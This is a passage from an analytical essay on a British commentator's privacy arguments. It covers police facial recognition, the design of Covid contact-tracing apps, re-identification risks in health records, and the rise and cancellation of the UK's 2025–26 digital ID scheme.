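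But no officer could memorise 18,000 faces or glance at 4.65 million, and the limits on the system are mostly rules that the police could change. Fixed cameras also make it easier to scan more often. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported in October that permanent cameras would start operating on Oxford Street in December. The comparison with a checkpoint exaggerates what happens now, but it fairly describes what the same equipment could do if it ran all day with a longer list.

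### Protest and public opinion

Harkness worries most about live facial recognition's effect on protest. She cites a survey from September 2025 in which almost half of British adults said they would be unlikely to attend a protest or picket line if it were in use. In her second piece the figure is around a third. Neither figure measures the cameras' effect, because many people would be unlikely to join a picket line anyway. A better survey would ask half the sample about a protest with cameras and half about one without.

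She concedes that the Met's choice of sites suggests its priority is street crime. The force classed 280 of its 295 deployments in 2026 as crime hotspots and 15 as events, several of them football matches.

She also acknowledges that most of the public disagrees with her. Few people oppose the technology completely, and supporters outnumber opponents even for its use at peaceful protests. The government's research found that majorities favour using it against fraud and antisocial behaviour. A slight majority would feel safer with it on their local high street and would give up some privacy to catch more criminals. The Met claims even higher support, 85% of Londoners in 2025 and 80% in 2026, but describes this as support for using it "to keep them safe". If the survey question used those words, it presupposed the benefit that Harkness disputes.

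These majorities are a strong argument that elected politicians are entitled to allow the cameras. They are a weaker answer to her objection in principle, because the people with the most to lose are those a future government might want to put on the list, and they will always be a minority.

### What British law allows

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. Police rely on their common law powers, and human rights, equality and data protection law set the limits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had scanned crowds in Cardiff, including people protesting outside a defence exhibition. The judges held that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over who to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and national guidance for police followed.

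When Harkness wrote her first piece, the Equality and Human Rights Commission considered the Metropolitan Police's policy incompatible with human rights. The High Court disagreed in April 2026. According to the Met, the court found that the policy contains clear, precise and effective safeguards. Two months later, Harkness acknowledged the ruling but still called the West End plan "a further erosion" of liberty. Her objection is consistent with the ruling that the policy is lawful, because she is arguing about what the law should permit.

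She rightly points to the European Union as stricter. EU law bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes. She mentions threats to life, terrorist attacks, and searches for missing people and certain victims, but leaves out an important exception that lets police look for suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder and rape. Some of the Met's arrests might therefore be allowed under EU law, though as she says, those for shoplifting would not.

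British ministers want clearer rules and more cameras. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and its accompanying *Options assessment* (2025) called the present oversight a "patchwork". The Home Office told Parliament that it wanted a framework that would allow use "at significantly greater scale". William Webster, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, wrote in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that he wanted a "meaningful regulatory regime" with it. A police reform bill is to contain the new rules, but the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that the details were still being worked out, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

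The committee also asked whether the bill would cover private companies. Mahmood pointed to existing case law and data protection duties. The consultation had dealt only with law enforcement. William Page criticises that limit in *Two cameras, two rules* and wants the same standards for police and private cameras in public spaces. If the bill stays as narrow as the consultation, it will give the woman from Manchester no new way to challenge Facewatch.

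## Which uses of personal data does she accept, and where does she draw the line?

Harkness dislikes cameras that check every passer-by, but she willingly shared personal data to help researchers track Covid-19. In the first months of the pandemic, she volunteered for apps that asked for much more personal information than a contact-tracing app did. She also said she would welcome human contact tracers, even though they were more intrusive than software. In *Back-up plan*, an article for the free-speech magazine *Index on Censorship*, Harkness (2020) gave as her reason that the virus was "a shared problem that needs shared solutions".

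### What a contact-tracing app tells the government

Contact tracing means finding and warning people whom an infected person may have infected. An app does this with Bluetooth, a short-range radio. Phones running the app send out random codes and store the codes of other phones nearby. Harkness cares so much about what happens to the codes next that she joked she would have been cornering people at parties to explain it, had there been any parties.

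Suppose Asha and Ben sit near each other on a train and Ben then tests positive. In a centralised system, his phone uploads the codes it has collected. A government server works out that one code came from Asha's phone and warns her. The government then has a record that the two phones were close together. Many thousands of uploads would add up to a map of who spends time with whom. The map would show phones instead of names, but officials could name many of the owners with a little extra information.

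In a decentralised system, Ben's phone uploads only the keys to its own codes. The server passes these on to every phone with the app, and Asha's phone checks them against the codes it has stored. If it finds a match, it warns her, and the server gets no record of who met whom.

England and Wales adopted a decentralised app built on software from Apple and Google. According to the UK Health Security Agency's privacy notice, *NHS COVID-19 app*, phones changed their codes every 15 minutes and kept other people's codes for 14 days. The notice discloses one small privacy risk: a user who had been near only one person could guess who had tested positive, which can also happen with human tracing.

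Harkness preferred decentralised apps because they were better for privacy, though she found it strange that two technology companies were in effect forcing them on governments. The British government had been testing a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, but abandoned it on 18 June 2020, the day before *Index* put her article online. Her complaint that social connections had become "fodder for state surveillance" applies much more to the abandoned app than to its replacement, which kept those connections on people's phones.

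### People or phones?

Harkness thought that an efficient tracing system had to be run by people. Evidence from the first year of the NHS COVID-19 app only partly supports her. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) found that human tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever infections surged, because the number of tracers was limited. The app had no such limit, and it could warn strangers on a train whom the infected person could not have named. Human tracers had the advantage when people mostly met at home or at school.

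Harkness also wrote that an effective app needs about 80% of smartphone users to run it, which was too pessimistic. At the peak, in June 2021, 13.9 million phones had contact tracing switched on, equivalent to 29% of people aged 16 or over. Yet Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app prevented about 1 million infections, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

The plausible range for infections is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, mainly because nobody measured how far people changed their behaviour after a warning. The central estimate assumes that people who were warned cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards. Some of the researchers also worked for the agency that ran the app or for a company that built it. But a change to the settings in October 2020 happened to provide evidence for their conclusion. It nearly tripled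 the number of warnings per case, and the estimated share of infections prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, which would be unlikely if the warnings had no effect.

### Did the emergency measures find other uses?

Harkness's main warning was that measures against the virus might prove "handy for other purposes later", and she quoted the political maxim about never letting a good crisis go to waste. Using data or powers for purposes beyond the original one is known as function creep. It had happened in Britain before with identity cards. The government issued them in 1939 for conscription, rationing and wartime security, then kept them until 1952, by which time police were demanding them from motorists.

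The app itself gave Harkness little to complain about. It closed on 27 April 2023. Phones deleted their keys after 14 days, and the server deleted any keys it had received after another 14. Anonymous records of how people used the app can be kept for 20 years, and researchers can apply to see the data behind the infection estimates. Harkness had predicted this, asking ironically who could object to further research that might help in future pandemics, but it happened in a mild form. The server never held a list of who had met whom, which is the data police would have found most tempting.

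Human tracers, by contrast, had to know names and phone numbers. In October 2020 the health department agreed to let police forces check, case by case, whether the tracing service had told someone to isolate. By then people could be fined for disobeying, so supporters could call this enforcement of the original purpose. But it still let the police use a health service's records as evidence, and some people may have avoided testing as a result. Harkness welcomed human tracing despite its intrusiveness, but it was the easier of the two systems to put to another use.

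She knew that human contact tracing had risks. She wrote that South Korea had contained the virus well but had also publicised which Seoul nightclubs infected people had visited, which led to the gay community being stigmatised. That harm came from what officials published, and a promise to delete the data later would not have prevented it.

### Research on public records

Harkness's 2021 debate with Emma Gordon, Guy Herbert and Tracey Follows was about whether researchers should have access to records that people gave to schools, doctors and tax offices for other reasons. The Battle of Ideas festival says it ran the session in partnership with ADR UK, the research programme that Gordon directed. It released a recording, but the published notes give only the speakers and the question, so they do not show which side Harkness took.

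A plan to copy the records of family doctors (GPs) in England into one central database had made the argument heated that summer. Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, dates the plan's launch to 12 May 2021 and notes that an earlier scheme, care.data, had failed because the public did not trust it. The new database would have been pseudonymised, with a code replacing each patient's name. According to Battle of Ideas, some critics called the plan a "data grab" for economic gain, while supporters said that secure research on such records was vital to better diagnosis and treatment.

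De-identification means removing or blurring details so that records are harder to link to a person. Its simplest form, removing names, often isn't enough. A hospital file without names might still give each patient's sex, year of birth, postcode district, and the month and reason for treatment. A district of 20,000 people has about 10,000 women, of whom perhaps 125 were born in 1984. Suppose a neighbour knows that one of them, Claire, broke her wrist in March 2019. If one woman in 6,000 breaks a wrist in a given month, the chance that any of the other 124 did so too is only about 2%. The one matching row is almost certainly Claire's, and the neighbour can read the rest of it, such as her treatment for depression.

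Blurring the details helps. If the file gives a ten-year age band instead of a year, and a county of a million people instead of a postcode district, about 62,500 women fit Claire's description. Around ten of them will have broken a wrist that month, and the neighbour can't tell which row is Claire's, but will still learn about her depression if all ten rows mention it. Researchers also can no longer use the blurred file to study a clinic in Claire's town, so research programmes usually also restrict who may see the records and what they may take away.

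Critics are therefore right that no file is ever perfectly anonymous, but the research may still be worth the risk. The Chartered Institute of Housing's *Data for good* cites the American economist Raj Chetty and his team, who used decades of tax records to show that children who move to a better area earn much more as adults. No survey could easily follow so many families for so long. The institute accepts that even pseudonymised tax records carry a small risk of re-identification. That risk has probably grown, since AI agents can now cheaply work out who someone is, as a neighbour might. Lermen and colleagues showed this with online profiles, but those agents had people's own writing to go on, whereas the GP database would have held only coded entries.

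While the argument continued, many patients opted out of letting the health service use their confidential records for research and planning. *Opt out rates over time* (2026), by medConfidential, shows that the proportion who had opted out rose from 2.2% to about 5.4% in 2021. By March 2025 it was 5.6%, or nearly 3.5 million people. The timing suggests that the plan prompted the 2021 rise. The lasting effect is harder to interpret, because some of these patients may have stopped worrying about the plan and never bothered to opt back in.

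Harkness's use of pandemic apps is the best evidence of what she might think of such research, but it isn't conclusive. She chose to join the app studies and knew what data she was giving them, whereas the GP plan would have included everyone who didn't object, many of whom had never heard of it.

### Digital ID and the next government

On 26 September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that people would keep on their phones. It would show their name, date of birth, photograph, and nationality or residency status, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. Anyone starting a new job would need one. Harkness replied the same day in a comment for UnHerd (2025).

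Starmer argued that the scheme would make it harder to work illegally and spare everyone else from "hunting around for an old utility bill" to prove who they were. He could also have made more of the privacy argument. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) points out that a well-designed digital ID lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A customer who shows a passport in a bar reveals much more.

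The argument about illegal work was weaker. Harkness granted that it put right-wing opponents of ID cards in a difficult position, because they also wanted less illegal migration. But employers already had to check that new staff were allowed to work in Britain. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop and Rutter observe that ministers never explained why an employer who ignored paper documents would be more careful with digital ones.

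Harkness worried about hackers, who had just published the details of children at a chain of nurseries. She also cited the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent people. But her main argument was about the power officials would gain if they could recognise the same person across tax, benefits, education and health records. Besides watching that person, a hostile government could refuse them housing or healthcare, or stop them from travelling. However much voters trusted Starmer, she wrote, "it's extremely difficult to take back such powers from other, future governments".

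She described the scheme as a comprehensive database, but the plan didn't go that far. Ministers proposed to leave the data in separate departments, according to Dunlop and Rutter. Using the same ID to log in to two services doesn't connect the records behind them either. Officials still have to work out which entries belong to the same person, and the National Audit Office reports that old systems and poor data make this hard. For now, these problems protect people from the state she described, though nobody should want to rely on them.

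Much would have depended on whether each person got a single number for all services. If the tax office and a hospital file a person under the same number, anyone holding both files can join them in seconds. If each uses its own number, joining the files requires a third body with a list that connects the two numbers, and that body can refuse. India's Aadhaar system used a single number, and had a series of security and privacy problems before the government made it safer.

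Britain's wartime identity cards support her argument about future governments, since they outlasted the war by nearly seven years. A later scheme gives some support to the other side. Tony Blair's government legislated for identity cards in the 2000s, Gordon Brown's began issuing them, and the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 abolished them. But the wartime cards are a better test of her claim, because few people had one of the new cards by 2010 and no public service depended on them. It's much harder to withdraw a card when every employer, clinic and benefits office has rebuilt its work around it.

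### Did the target work?

Harkness ended her comment by suggesting that Starmer might have done his opponents a favour. Under the Conservatives, she argued, departments had been creating a digital ID "by stealth", gradually attaching each person's National Insurance number to their records across departments. People don't march against that kind of gradual change, but Starmer had "painted a target" by announcing his plan openly.

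The petition against the scheme had passed a million signatures when she wrote. It eventually reached nearly 3 million, the second-highest total on record, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). In January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory part after many of its MPs warned the public would not accept it. In May a parliamentary committee said rushed planning had left the scheme "doomed to fail", according to Think Digital Partners' *Government warned digital ID fiasco damaged public trust* (2026). Andy Burnham cancelled what was left when he replaced Starmer in July.

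Public opposition probably explains the retreat in January, but money and a change of leader mattered at least as much in the cancellation. Burnham had worked on Blair's identity cards as a junior minister, and days after Starmer's announcement he warned that the new scheme could take a great deal of time and come to nothing. Official forecasters put its cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Burnham's spokesperson said the time and money would go to needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

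The government kept more digital services than the headlines suggested. PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026) lists them: the GOV.UK app, the One Login system for government services, a digital wallet for official documents, and a planned digital driving licence. Employers must still check that new staff may work in Britain. Dunlop and Rutter expect these checks to become digital, with private companies supplying the technology. About 275 firms already offer such identity services.

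In late 2026 Britain has no government-issued digital ID and no current plan for one, but it is still building several of the parts. This fits Harkness's contrast between an open proposal and gradual change fairly well. Opponents defeated the openly proposed scheme, but a driving licence on a phone seems unlikely to draw a petition with 3 million signatures. Still, "stealth" is too strong a word for projects that ministers have announced publicly, and a digital licence is not a national register.

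### Where the line falls

The amount of personal detail does not explain Harkness's choices. She accepted human tracers, who ask where people have been and whom they have seen, and research apps that collected more than the tracing app did. Yet she rejected a card with a name, a photograph and a few other facts.

Purpose explains more about where she draws the line, and she comes close to stating it as a condition. In 2020 she accepted intrusion to deal with a particular disease, and objected in advance to anyone using the same measures for something else. Digital ID was not limited to one purpose. Before they had built any of it, ministers presented it first as a tool against illegal work, then as a convenience for people using public services. She also wanted the 2020 measures to have an end date. *Index* summed up her argument as a demand to "get our privacy back at the end of the crisis",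 but an identity scheme isn't tied to a crisis, so it has no such end point.

Consent matters to her. She stressed that she had joined the research apps voluntarily, and she objected to shops that treat walking past a sign as agreement. But consent can't be a strict requirement for her, because she also accepted human contact tracing, in which infected people name friends who haven't been asked. This suggests she will do without individual consent when the need is urgent and shared, though she never states this as a rule. Similarly, she says it is better to keep data on people's own phones, but she accepted human tracers and researchers, who can't work that way.

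Harkness's clearest dividing line is what the holder of the data can do to the person. She warns that a digital ID system could be used "to intervene in" people's lives. It is reasonable to infer that this is also why she tolerates research, since a researcher who studies a thousand patients has no power to refuse any of them a job or a home. The same idea explains why shop watchlists concern her, while an advertiser's wrong guess about her sex only made her laugh.

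A harder case would be a digital ID that met the conditions Big Brother Watch (2026) set in its response to the government's consultation. The campaign group wanted users to control what they share, with no single number for each person and no record of where they use the ID. It also wanted a legal right to use paper documents, because without one a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice. Such an ID would address most of the concerns Harkness raised in 2025, but not her point about future governments, since a later Parliament could repeal the right to use paper documents after most people had stopped carrying them.
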